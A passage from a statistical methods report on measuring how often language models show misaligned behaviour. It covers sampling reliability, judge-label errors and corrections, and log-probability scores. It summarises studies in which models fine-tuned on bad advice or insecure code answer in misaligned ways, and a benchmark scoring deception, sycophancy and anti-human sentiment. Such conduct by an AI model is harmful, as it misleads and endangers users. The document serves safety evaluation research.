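Suppose the settings are right and the labels are correct. An observed rate from a few generations is still a noisy measurement. With $k$ independent samples from a prompt whose behaviour rate is $r$, the observed rate has variance $r(1-r)/k$. Reliability compares this noise with the real differences between prompts. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the true rates across prompts, the reliability is

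$$R_k = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \mathbb{E}[r(1-r)]/k}.$$

The formula becomes simple if the true rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. Its mean is $\mu = a/(a+b)$ and its variance is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{a+b+1}.$$

Since $\mathbb{E}[r(1-r)] = \mu(1-\mu) - \sigma^2$, the average noise of a single sample is

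$$\mathbb{E}[r(1-r)] = \mu(1-\mu)\,\frac{a+b}{a+b+1} = (a+b)\,\sigma^2.$$

Substituting this into the reliability and cancelling $\sigma^2$ gives

$$R_k = \frac{k}{k+a+b}.$$

When the number of samples per prompt equals $a+b$, half the variance in the observed rates comes from real differences between prompts. Raising this share, the reliability, to 0.8 takes four times as many samples.

Noise in the rates weakens their correlation with the score. The noise averages to zero for every prompt, so it leaves the covariance between score and rate unchanged on average, but it increases the variance of the rates, which appears in the denominator of Pearson's formula. The psychologist Charles Spearman published the resulting attenuation formula in 1904:

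$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \rho_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_s\,R_k},$$

where $R_s$ is the reliability of the score. It is effectively 1 for a fixed target in a model that answers directly, and lower when the score averages over sampled chains of thought.

The table applies the formula to a true correlation of 0.8 in two invented sets of prompts. In the first set, the rates follow Beta(0.5, 4.5) and average 10%, though half are below about 5%. In the second, they follow Beta(1, 99) and average 1%.

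| Samples per prompt | Reliability, Beta(0.5, 4.5) | Observed correlation | Reliability, Beta(1, 99) | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

Two researchers with the same model, prompts and score could thus report correlations of 0.33 and 0.78 just because one sampled each prompt once and the other a hundred times. Published correlations are hard to compare unless papers report the number of samples per prompt and some estimate of reliability.

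A low average rate alone does not make reliability low. Beta(0.05, 4.95) also has a mean of 1%, but its parameters add up to 5, so its reliabilities are the same as in the first column. Nearly all of its prompts have rates close to zero and a few have high rates, so a handful of samples is enough to tell the two groups apart. In Beta(1, 99), by contrast, the rates all lie within a few percentage points of each other.

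Lowering the temperature often raises reliability, because it pushes rates towards 0 or 1, where repeated samples agree. Greedy decoding is the limiting case, and its one generation per prompt is perfectly repeatable if the system is deterministic. But in the two-prompt example, greedy decoding would record a rate of zero for both prompts, although their rates at temperature 1 are 40% and 60%.

The attenuation formula is exact for Pearson's coefficient on raw rates but only approximate for rank correlations. It can fail badly for the log rate or the log-odds, because the noise no longer averages to zero after the transformation. On those scales, the binomial regression from the previous section can model the sampling noise directly, with an extra term for variation between prompts.

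### Spending a fixed budget

A researcher who can afford 2,000 generations has to choose between more prompts and more samples from each. Fisher's transformation makes the options comparable. The inverse hyperbolic tangent of a correlation has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, where $n$ is the number of prompts, so

$$z = \sqrt{n-3}\;\operatorname{artanh}(\rho_{\text{observed}})$$

gives the distance from zero in standard errors. The following values assume Beta(0.5, 4.5) rates and a true correlation of 0.8. They are approximate, since yes/no labels do not follow the bell curve that the formula assumes.

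| Prompts | Samples each | Expected observed correlation | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.33 | 15.1 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.43 | 14.4 |
| 400 | 5 | 0.57 | 12.8 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.72 | 8.8 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.78 | 4.3 |

The design with the lowest correlation detects the association most reliably, because a new prompt adds a data point with its own score and true rate, while generating again from the same prompt only reduces the noise in an existing point.

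The advantage is smaller when the aim is to estimate the true correlation. If the researcher knew the reliability exactly and divided the observed correlation by the square root of that reliability, the 95% interval would run from about 0.70 to 0.89 with 2,000 prompts and from about 0.68 to 0.89 with 100.

In practice the reliability is unknown, and it can't be estimated from one sample per prompt. A label of 1 could come from a prompt that produces the behaviour 90% of the time or from one that produces it 2% of the time. Two samples per prompt allow only an imprecise estimate. Among 1,000 prompts in the example, only about 25 would show the behaviour in both samples, and the estimated reliability of a single sample would have a standard error of about 0.04 around its true value of 0.17. Correcting the observed correlation of 0.43 for the plausible range of reliabilities would give anything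 from about 0.67 to more than 1. With 400 prompts and five samples each, every prompt gives ten pairs of samples to compare, and the loss in $z$ is modest.

The calculation also leaves out the work of adding prompts. Each prompt needs a matched pair of completions to compute a margin, and someone has to write or generate the pair and check that it matches. Haseeb and Tahir assembled 69 such prompts after reviewing the responses for alignment, coherence and meaning. If the number of prompts is fixed at 69, any additional generations must be repeated samples from the same prompts. Under the same assumptions, $z$ rises from 2.8 with one sample per prompt to 7.3 with 20, but only to 8.5 with 100, close to the limit of 8.9 for perfectly measured rates.

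### Split-half correction

The samples themselves can provide an estimate of reliability. The researcher divides each prompt's $k$ samples at random into two halves, computes an observed rate in each, and correlates the two rates across prompts. This correlation, $R_{k/2}$, is the reliability of half the data. The Spearman–Brown formula converts it to the reliability of all of it:

$$R_k = \frac{2R_{k/2}}{1 + R_{k/2}}.$$

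In the Beta(0.5, 4.5) example with 20 samples, two sets of ten would correlate at 0.67. The formula converts this to a reliability of 0.80 for all 20 samples, and dividing the observed correlation of 0.72 by $\sqrt{0.80}$ recovers the true value of 0.8. The result of any single split depends on chance, so researchers usually average over many random splits. They should also report the uncorrected correlation, because the corrected one describes a hypothetical study with unlimited samples.

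The method fails when rates are near zero. Suppose 100 prompts all have rates around 0.1% and each gets 20 samples. The 2,000 generations will contain about two cases on average, almost certainly on different prompts. A prompt with a case in one half then has none in the other, so the correlation between halves is zero or slightly negative, and the correction would require dividing by zero or taking the square root of a negative number. If one half contains no cases, the correlation is undefined.

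Conversely, a single unusual prompt can produce a high reliability that doesn't apply to the rest. If one prompt has a rate of 30% and the other 99 have rates around 0.05%, the halves will often correlate above 0.9 because the same prompt stands out in both. That reliability is correct for the raw rates, since nearly all their variance comes from that prompt. But the data provide almost no information about the order of the other 99, which may be what the researcher hoped the score would predict. Repeating the analysis without the most extreme prompts would reveal this.

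Split halves only capture noise that differs from one sample to the next. If a judge makes the same mistake on every response to a prompt, that mistake produces agreement between the halves, which is counted as a true difference in the correction.

### Noise from the choice and wording of prompts

Prompts are themselves a sample, usually from a much larger set that a researcher could have used. This matters most when a study averages rates over prompts to compare models or checkpoints. With $n$ randomly chosen prompts and $k$ samples from each, the variance of a model's average observed rate is

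$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[r(1-r)]}{nk}.$$

The first part comes from the choice of prompts and the second from sampling. Only the second shrinks as $k$ grows.

The common protocol of eight questions with fifty answers each looks weak by this measure. If the rates follow a Beta(0.5, 4.5) distribution, the standard error of the average is 4.5 percentage points, and even unlimited answers to the same eight questions would reduce it only to 4.3. A researcher who counted only the sampling noise within each question would report 1.4. Using the same 400 generations on 400 different prompts would give a standard error of 1.5.

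Haseeb and Tahir's results suggest that the choice of prompts can substantially affect the measured misalignment rate. They tested three models, fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice respectively, with 168 prompts and eight generations per prompt, and observed misalignment rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%. On a separate test with nine prompts and sixteen generations per prompt, the rates were 38.9%, 50.7% and 41.7%. Sampling error in 144 generations is only about four percentage points, so most of the increase must come from the prompts. The nine prompts came from the benchmark that the researchers had built from reviewed pairs of aligned and misaligned responses, so they were not a random selection, and the way the benchmark was built may have favoured prompts that elicit misalignment.

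The intervals on the nine-prompt results come from a bootstrap over prompts. Each of its 10,000 repetitions draws nine prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the generations for each prompt drawn, and recomputes the result. The spread of the results reflects both kinds of noise. Resampling individual generations would have treated the nine prompts as the only ones of interest.

The test compared each model with a version in which five of its attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, had been replaced. For the medical model, the misalignment rate fell by 16.0 points, with an interval from 5.6 to 27.1. Across the three models, the intervals are 2% to 24% wider than they would be if all the generations had been independent. The increase in width is small because both versions answered the same prompts, so a prompt that raised the rate in both had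 little effect on the comparison. A study across models or checkpoints gets the same benefit from using identical prompts for each one, although differences in how they react to particular prompts still add noise. Nine prompts are also very few for a bootstrap, which cannot represent kinds of prompt missing from the sample.

The wording of a prompt adds variation even when there is no sampling noise. Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities directly, so repeating a query would have returned the same values. They presented every pair of violations in both orders, and in 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order changed the model's ranking of the seven moral principles or where its choices failed to form a ranking. In one set for Grok, violations of physical care went from the worst of the seven to the second-least bad.

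Such effects count as noise if the score and the generations use different wordings, because an effect that changes only one of them weakens the correlation. If both use exactly the same prompt, a wording that makes the behaviour more likely can affect both, and the correlation rightly includes it. Tan and colleagues computed their log-probabilities with the system prompt "Respond in a single word." Anyone checking that score against free generation would need to sample under the same instruction, or the check would also test whether the instruction changes the behaviour. If the conclusions should hold beyond one wording, researchers can write several versions of each prompt, or present the options in both orders, and average the scores and the rates over the same versions.

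## Errors in the judge's labels

Judges sometimes mislabel generations, which the analysis so far has ignored. The effect on a correlation depends mostly on whether mistakes are equally common on every prompt and model. Constant error rates add noise, which more generations can overcome. If the error rates vary with the score, they can create a correlation where none exists, and more generations only make it look more certain.

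### Constant error rates

Let Se be a judge's sensitivity, Sp its specificity and $r$ the true behaviour rate. The judge correctly flags a share $\text{Se}\,r$ of all generations and wrongly flags a share $(1-\text{Sp})(1-r)$. Adding the two gives the judged rate:

$$\tilde r = \text{Se}\,r + (1-\text{Sp})(1-r) = (\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1)\,r + (1-\text{Sp}).$$

The slope $J = \text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1$, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags at random. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 has a $J$ of 0.87, and its judged rate never falls below 3%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judged rate is too high when the true rate is below $(1-\text{Sp})/(2-\text{Se}-\text{Sp})$ and too low when it is above. For the example judge, that threshold is 23%.

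With unlimited samples per prompt, these errors would not affect a Pearson correlation on raw rates, because the judged rate is a straight-line function of the true rate. A Spearman correlation would also be unchanged, provided $J$ is positive.

The log of the rate is more sensitive to these errors. For the same four prompts, with true rates of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the judged rates are 3.01%, 3.09%, 3.87% and 11.7%. A score that correlates perfectly with the log of the true rate has a correlation of only 0.86 with the log of the judged rate. Telling the first two prompts apart by two standard errors would take about 5,400 generations from each with a perfect judge, but about 390,000 with this one.

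Real studies have finite samples, in which false flags add variance to the observed rates. The table below repeats the earlier example of a true correlation of 0.8, with rates averaging 10% under Beta(0.5, 4.5) and 1% under Beta(1, 99).

| Samples per prompt | Beta(0.5, 4.5), perfect judge | Beta(0.5, 4.5), imperfect judge | Beta(1, 99), perfect judge | Beta(1, 99), imperfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
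| 1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.33 |

To reach the same reliability as with a perfect judge, a researcher needs 1.6 times as many generations per prompt in the first set and five times as many in the second. The researcher can account for this loss with a split-half correction without knowing Se or Sp, because errors at constant rates affect each generation independently and so reduce the agreement between the halves.

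Some studies correlate the score directly with the label of a single generation. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the score once the true label is known, they shrink the covariance between score and label by a factor of $J$. They also change the variance of the labels, from $\pi(1-\pi)$ to $\tilde\pi(1-\tilde\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the true share of ones and $\tilde\pi$ the judged share. The correlation is therefore multiplied by

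$$f = (\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1)\sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{\tilde\pi(1-\tilde\pi)}},$$

which is also the correlation between the true and the judged labels. For the same judge, $f$ is 0.88 when 30% of generations show the behaviour, but 0.57 when 2% do. In the second case the judge flags 4.7% of generations, and about 62% of its flags are false.

### Errors that differ between prompts or models

Suppose two models both show a behaviour in 10% of their generations, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 on both. Its specificity is 0.98 on the first model and 0.92 on the second, perhaps because the second writes in a blunter style. The judged rates are then 10.8% and 16.2%, so any score that is higher for the second model will appear to predict the behaviour.

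The same mechanism can reverse a real relationship. If three models have true rates of 12%, 10% and 8%, and the judge's specificity on them is 0.98, 0.95 and 0.92, the judged rates are 12.6%, 13.5% and 14.6%. A score that ranked the models perfectly by true rate would have a rank correlation of −1 with the labels. For uncommon behaviours, variation in specificity matters much more than variation in sensitivity. At a true rate of 10%, a one-point drop in specificity raises the judged rate by 0.9 points, while a one-point drop in sensitivity lowers it by 0.1 points.

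Across prompts, a shared cause such as length can influence both the score and the judge's mistakes. Longer targets have lower summed log-probabilities, and judges tend to favour longer answers. For example, half the prompts might call for short answers and have 20-token targets, while the other half call for long answers and have 80-token targets. At −1 nat per token, the scores are −20 and −80. The true rates are unrelated to length, but the judge's specificity is 0.92 on short answers and 0.98 on long ones. If the true rates follow Beta(0.5, 4.5), the score correlates with the judged rate at 0.25, although its correlation with the true rate is zero. If they follow Beta(1, 99), it correlates with the judged rate at 0.96, because the true rates vary so little that the judge's mistakes cause nearly all the variation in the judged rate.

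A split-half check would not reveal this bias. Dividing the score by the number of tokens would remove the correlation in this example, and so would using a margin between length-matched completions. Neither change would help if the shared cause were something other than length, such as the topic of the prompt.

Nadaf's reversal, in which the judge flagged more answers from the models trained on educational code than from those trained on insecure code, could have a similar explanation. Nadaf reports average coherence grades of 85 to 91 for the educational models and 93 to 95 for the insecure ones. If the judge mistook some confused answers for misaligned ones, its specificity would be lower on the educational models. With a true rate of 3% in both groups and a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.99 on the insecure models and 0.955 on the educational ones would give judged rates of 3.7%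 and 7.1%, close to the averages he found after 375 steps. The judge flagged none of the untouched model's 400 answers, so its specificity was high on that model, but this does not establish how it performed on the others. Human labels for a random sample from each group would test the explanation.

### Why repeating the judge has limited value

Running the judge several times on each answer and taking a majority vote can remove mistakes that change from run to run. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless answers. If every harmless answer has a 3% chance of being flagged on each run, a vote over three runs reduces the false-positive rate to about 0.3%. But if the judge always flags the same 3% of answers, the vote leaves the rate at 3%. If it flags some harmless answers 60% of the time, the vote raises the false-positive rate for those answers to 65%.

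A grade computed from the judge's probabilities over all possible numbers, as Domingues and colleagues do, already averages over the random choice of number, so repeating the same call adds almost nothing. High agreement between runs shows only that the judge is consistent.

Using different judges helps to the extent that their mistakes differ. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives an example in which the mistakes were too similar. Arawjo averaged the grades that six judges from six providers gave to 860 essays by English learners on four topics. The averaged grades showed a highly significant difference between the topics ($p = 0.00019$), although trained human raters had found no significant difference ($p = 0.47$). This was mainly because the averaged grades were 0.15 points too high for one topic, on a five-point scale, and 0.06 points too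 low for another.

Checking those grades against 30 human-rated essays per topic would have given a kappa of 0.66, which is conventionally called substantial agreement. This was a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In Arawjo's simulations of yes/no labels with no true difference between conditions, tests on the raw judge labels still found a difference about 37% of the time at a kappa of 0.81, compared with an intended rate of 5%. For grades on a five-point scale, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because a statistical test detects a judge's consistent bias more easily when there is little random noise.

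### Correcting the judged rate

If Se and Sp are known, solving the equation for the judged rate recovers the true one. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

$$\hat r_{RG} = \frac{\tilde r + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1}.$$

Applied with the right specificity for each model, it turns both 10.8% and 16.2% back into 10%. In practice, researchers estimate Se and Sp from a calibration set, meaning responses that have both a human label and a judge label. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

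$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat r_{RG}) = \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{\tilde r(1-\tilde r)}{n} + (1-r)^2\,\frac{\text{Sp}(1-\text{Sp})}{m_0} + r^2\,\frac{\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{m_1}\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of judged responses, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of true negatives and true positives in the calibration set. More judged responses shrink only the first term. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and a judged rate of 30%, they calculate that a 95% interval narrower than ten percentage points takes about 200 human labels, even with unlimited judged responses.

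Correcting the judged rates with the same Se and Sp values for every prompt or model does not change the Pearson or Spearman correlation, because the corrected rates are a linear function of the judged ones. If the errors are constant, the correction makes the rates more accurate, but the correlation did not need it. The correction can change a correlation computed on a log scale, but a prompt with no flags gets a negative corrected rate (here −3.4%), which has no logarithm.

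Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes a different approach. Instead of modelling sensitivity and specificity, it starts from the human labels and uses the judge to reduce their sampling noise. With $\bar b$ the average human label in the calibration set, $\tilde r_{\text{cal}}$ the judged rate in that set and $\tilde r_{\text{rest}}$ the judged rate in the remaining responses, the estimate is

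$$\hat r_{PPI} = \bar b + \lambda\,(\tilde r_{\text{rest}} - \tilde r_{\text{cal}}).$$

The original method sets $\lambda$ to 1. A refinement called PPI++ uses the value that minimises the variance, so a poor judge gets little weight. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that in large samples even the original method has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen. For yes/no labels, PPI++ with the best $\lambda$ reaches the lowest variance possible without further assumptions.

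Their formulas give the following standard errors, in percentage points, for a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, assuming 200 randomly chosen human labels and unlimited judged responses.

| Method | True rate 30% | True rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| PPI with $\lambda = 1$ | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| PPI++ | 1.6 | 0.8 |

For the rare behaviour, Rogan–Gladen is less precise than ignoring the judge. However, it can use a calibration set whose true rate differs from that of the responses under study, as long as Se and Sp are the same in both. Lee and colleagues show that PPI can be biased when the true rates differ, because it requires the calibration set to be a random sample of the responses under study.

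PPI can also correct a relationship with the score. The researcher regresses the judge's label on the score across all generations. In the calibration set, the researcher then regresses the judge's error (its label minus the human label) on the score, and subtracts the second slope from the first:

$$\hat\beta = \hat\beta_{\text{judge, all}} - \hat\beta_{\text{error, calibration}}.$$

In the length example with rates averaging 10%, the judged rate is 5.4 points higher for the short answers, which gives a slope of 0.0009 per nat. The judge's average error is also higher for these answers by the same amount, so the corrected slope is zero. The correlation for single generations is $\hat\beta$ times the standard deviation of the score, divided by the standard deviation of the true labels, $\sqrt{\hat r(1-\hat r)}$.

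The calibration set has to be large enough to measure the slope of the judge's errors against the score. In this example the errors correlate with the score at only about 0.12, so the set needs roughly 300 randomly sampled human labels to put that slope two standard errors from zero. A smaller set can easily miss a bias that creates a clear correlation in a large judged dataset.

Arawjo's open-source package, evalstats, applies PPI++ to nine common statistical tests. For the essays, the corrected test found no significant difference between topics ($p = 0.31$). He repeated the analysis 300 times, randomly choosing which 30 essays per topic had human labels, and the corrected tests produced a false finding 3.7% of the time. The package's tests compare conditions and do not cover correlations, but Arawjo notes that software from PPI's developers handles regression coefficients.

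He also simulated a length bias that hid a real improvement. Instructions to write plainly raised the true quality of interview feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but made it shorter, and the simulated judge gave longer answers higher grades. On 60 pairs of answers, the raw grades differed by −0.08 points, with a 95% interval from −1.15 to 0.98. With human labels for 15 items in each condition, the corrected estimate was 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. But over 60 simulated draws, the correction changed the verdict only about 63% of the time, so a calibration set this small is often inconclusive.

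### Why comparing models is more fragile

Calibrating the judge once and reusing the result for every model saves human labels, but it can make comparisons worse. In the example of two models with equal true rates, using the average specificity of 0.95 for both gives corrected rates of 6.8% and 13.2%, so the false gap grows from 5.4 points to 6.4. Dividing by $J$ magnifies any difference between the judged rates, including one caused by the judge's errors, and the magnification is greater for a weaker judge.

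*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case using biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. The study compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using Mistral Large to judge whether each answer was correct. The judge's $J$ was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

| Method | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
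| True difference | +0.048 | |
| Raw judge labels | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |

Shared calibration gave the wrong sign and an error more than twice that of the raw labels. Calibrating each model separately removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ gave the right sign but overestimated the difference. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, produced the same pattern.

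Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model, along with the difference in $J$ between models and its interval. He warns that an interval containing zero does not make shared calibration safe. On mathematics questions, the interval for Mistral Large contained zero, and Mistral Large and Gemma were almost equally accurate, with a true difference of 0.003. Gemma's measured accuracy was still significantly lower with the raw labels, by 0.046, and shared calibration nearly doubled the gap to 0.089.

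These results compare two models at a time, and they concern correct answers rather than misaligned behaviour. In an across-model correlation, the same biases would move individual models' points up or down. Biases unrelated to the score act as noise and weaken the correlation, but if the judge makes more false-positive errors on models with higher scores, those errors strengthen it. With only a few models, such an association between errors and scores can easily arise by chance.

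### How accurate current judges are

Domingues and colleagues checked their judges for EMERGE, a benchmark of eight misaligned behaviours, against 425 human-labelled responses. The Cohen's kappa values below measure agreement on whether a response is misaligned, using a held-out part of that set.

| Behaviour | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Sycophancy | 0.61 | 0.68 |
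| Deception | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Dangerous content | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Anti-human sentiment | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Abusive or toxic content | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Discrimination | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.59 | 0.60 |

Each behaviour has only 14 to 32 labelled responses, so the individual values are very uncertain. Both intervals in the row for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk run from just below zero to above 0.6. The averages are more informative and suggest that judge error is large enough to matter in any correlation that uses such labels.

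The two judges agreed with each other, at an average kappa of 0.80 across the behaviours, more than they agreed with people, and they ranked the eight tested models identically. On the roughly 185 responses used to select the judges, kappa with the human labels was 0.74 for Llama and 0.62 for GPT-4.1 mini. Averaging the two judges' grades gave 0.73, no better than Llama alone. The judges may share mistakes, or they may have agreed less with people because the human-labelled set deliberately included many difficult responses. If difficult responses were the whole explanation, reweighting the 185 responses to match the full collection should have raised agreement with people. Reweighting lowered kappa to 0.59 for Llama and 0.53 for GPT-4.1 mini, though these estimates are only about as precise as 35 labels would give.

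Kappa also depends on how common the behaviour is. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 has a kappa of 0.88 when 30% of responses show the behaviour and 0.52 when 2% do. Kappa can therefore differ between rows of the table even when the judge's error rates are the same. Estimating how much judge error has distorted a correlation requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity, ideally for each model and each range of the score.

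The grading scale probably matters less than the choice of judge. Nadaf objected that his judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-72B, used only about ten distinct grades. But when Domingues and colleagues had Llama grade from 0 to 9 instead of 0 to 100, its verdicts changed on only 3.1% of responses, and its kappa was 0.75 instead of 0.74. Qwen2.5-72B had a kappa of 0.61 in the same comparison, though its instructions differed from Nadaf's. Coarse grades make the exact threshold more important, because moving it past a common grade reclassifies many answers.

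Domingues and colleagues cite a finding by Gupta and colleagues that misalignment rates shift substantially when the same outputs are graded with different judges or thresholds. A threshold trades sensitivity against specificity, and the best choice depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.70 and raises specificity from 0.97 to 0.995. For single generations, the factor $f$ rises from 0.57 to 0.71 when the true rate is 2%, but falls from 0.88 to 0.78 when it is 30%. Researchers should choose the threshold using separate human labels, because choosing the one that gives the highest correlation with the score would favour thresholds whose errors happen to correlate with the score.

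Restrictions on log-probabilities also limit the choice of judge. Domingues and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra and several GPT-5 models because of these restrictions. The GPT-5 models return at most five token probabilities, and a high probability of the refusal marker can push the numerical grades off such a short list.

### Spending a budget of human labels

For an across-model correlation, the safest approach is to have humans label some responses from every model. Arawjo recommends at least 30 random human labels per condition, and his software reports no corrected statistics with fewer than 15. His rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its labels and human ones ($f^2$ above) is at least 0.4, and not if it is below 0.2. The example judge has an $f^2$ of 0.77 at a true rate of 30% and 0.33 at 2%. The calibration set must exclude any labels used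 to improve the judge's instructions, because a judge tuned on those responses will look more accurate than it is.

Random labelling is inefficient for rare behaviours. With a true rate of 2%, the judge flags 4.7% of responses, so 200 random labels cover only about nine flagged ones. A researcher can instead sample flagged and unflagged responses separately. If $\tilde r$ is the judged rate, $a$ the share of flagged responses that people confirm and $c$ the share of unflagged responses in which people find the behaviour, the true rate is

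$$r = \tilde r\,a + (1-\tilde r)\,c.$$

The variance is lowest when the ratio of flagged to unflagged responses labelled is $\tilde r\sqrt{a(1-a)}$ to $(1-\tilde r)\sqrt{c(1-c)}$. In this example, that means about 69 flagged and 131 unflagged responses. The standard error falls to 0.5 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for PPI++ on 200 random labels and 1.0 for the random labels alone. The raters shouldn't know which responses the judge flagged, which model wrote them or what the score was.

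Every response must have some chance of selection, and the analysis must use the actual sampling rates. Domingues and colleagues designed the EMERGE labelling sample for another purpose, to tell candidate judges apart, so they sampled heavily from rare and disputed cases. This is why the reweighted estimates were so imprecise. They also sampled nothing from a group that made up about a quarter of the responses, so no reweighting can estimate how often the judges were wrong in that group.

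Suppose a study has 20 models with true rates around 10%, and 1,000 human labels. Labelling 50 responses per model, about 17 flagged and 33 unflagged, gives each corrected rate a standard error of about two percentage points. If the true rates vary between models with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the corrected rates have a reliability of about 0.86, which is enough to preserve most of a real correlation. But 33 unflagged responses will often contain no missed cases, which makes the estimate of $c$ unstable. One compromise is to estimate specificity separately for each model and assume that sensitivity is similar across models, since differences in sensitivity have little effect at low rates.

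In an across-prompt study, the researcher can't calibrate the judge on each of several hundred prompts. The researcher needs calibration labels that cover many prompts and the whole range of the score, to estimate how the judge's errors change with the score and subtract that slope. When comparing checkpoints, labels from early and late in training matter most, because a judge that is accurate on the original model's answers may become less accurate as training changes their style.

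## Correlation within one model

A study of a single model avoids the problem that a judge may be more accurate on some models than on others. It can also have hundreds of data points, because each prompt supplies one. The correlation across prompts shows whether a score identifies the prompts on which the model is most likely to show the behaviour.

### Setting up the comparison

The researcher fixes the model, checkpoint, system prompt and sampling settings, then chooses a set of prompts. For each prompt, the researcher writes a target completion or a matched pair and computes its score, using the same prompt the model will answer. The model then answers each prompt several times, and a judge labels the answers to give an observed rate for that prompt. With 300 prompts and ten generations each, the correlation has 300 data points, not 3,000.

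The researcher should write the targets before looking at any generations. Targets copied from the model's own answers exist only for prompts on which the behaviour occurred, and a model tends to give its own wording a high probability. Choosing targets this way could produce a correlation by itself.

A finer version of the design also holds the prompt fixed and correlates scores with labels across repeated generations, so differences between prompts can't explain the result. But because a fixed target would have the same score each time, the researcher has to score each sampled response instead, which changes what the score measures.

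### What the log-probability of a sampled response measures

At temperature 1, the average log-probability of a model's responses to a prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}[L(o \mid x)] = \sum_o p(o \mid x)\log p(o \mid x) = -H(x),$$

where $H(x)$ is the entropy of the responses, which is high when they are long and varied. Correlating this average with a behaviour rate across prompts tests whether the behaviour is more common where the model's responses are more predictable. If a model refuses in one stock phrase and complies in many different ways, compliance will go with low log-probability. A fixed target refers to the behaviour directly, so the two kinds of score can give opposite signs on the same prompts.

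Within one prompt, the sign depends partly on how common the behaviour is. The probability of a response that shows the behaviour is the behaviour rate $r$ times the probability of that response given that the behaviour occurs. Let $H_1$ be the entropy among responses that show the behaviour and $H_0$ the entropy among those that do not. Taking logarithms and averaging within each group gives

$$\mathbb{E}[L \mid B=1] - \mathbb{E}[L \mid B=0] = \log\frac{r}{1-r} + H_0 - H_1.$$

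If the two groups are equally varied, the correlation is positive when the behaviour occurs in more than half the responses and negative when it occurs in fewer. At a rate of 1%, responses that show the behaviour average 4.6 nats lower than the others. A negative within-prompt correlation may therefore mean only that the behaviour is rare, so it is not evidence against a score based on a fixed target.

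### Probability and correctness on six benchmarks

Zenn and Geiping score the sampled text and compare several levels of correlation using the same models and questions. They label correctness rather than a propensity such as how often a model deceives or refuses. Most training text is correct, which gives some reason to expect correct answers to be more probable. No similar argument applies to most propensities, so the study is better evidence about how the level of analysis matters than about how well log-probabilities predict misbehaviour.

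Zenn and Geiping tested 14 models: four sizes of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, each in a base and a post-trained version. A base model has only learned to continue text, while a post-trained one has been trained further to follow instructions. The six benchmarks cover competition mathematics (MATH500), graduate-level science (GPQA), three academic subjects from MMLU, programming (HumanEval), medical examinations (MedQA) and instructions with checkable requirements such as a minimum length (IFEval). They used up to 500 prompts from each. To limit compute, they capped responses at 3,072 tokens and mostly tested the models without a separate reasoning stage.

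They also varied the decoding method, using eight in total. Low temperature, top-k, top-p and ε-sampling change the next-token probabilities, the last by removing tokens whose probability is below a small threshold. Beam search keeps several partial responses and extends the most probable ones, and best-of-N samples $N$ responses and keeps the most probable. Scalable power sampling and power-SMC approximately sample complete responses from the model's distribution raised to a power.

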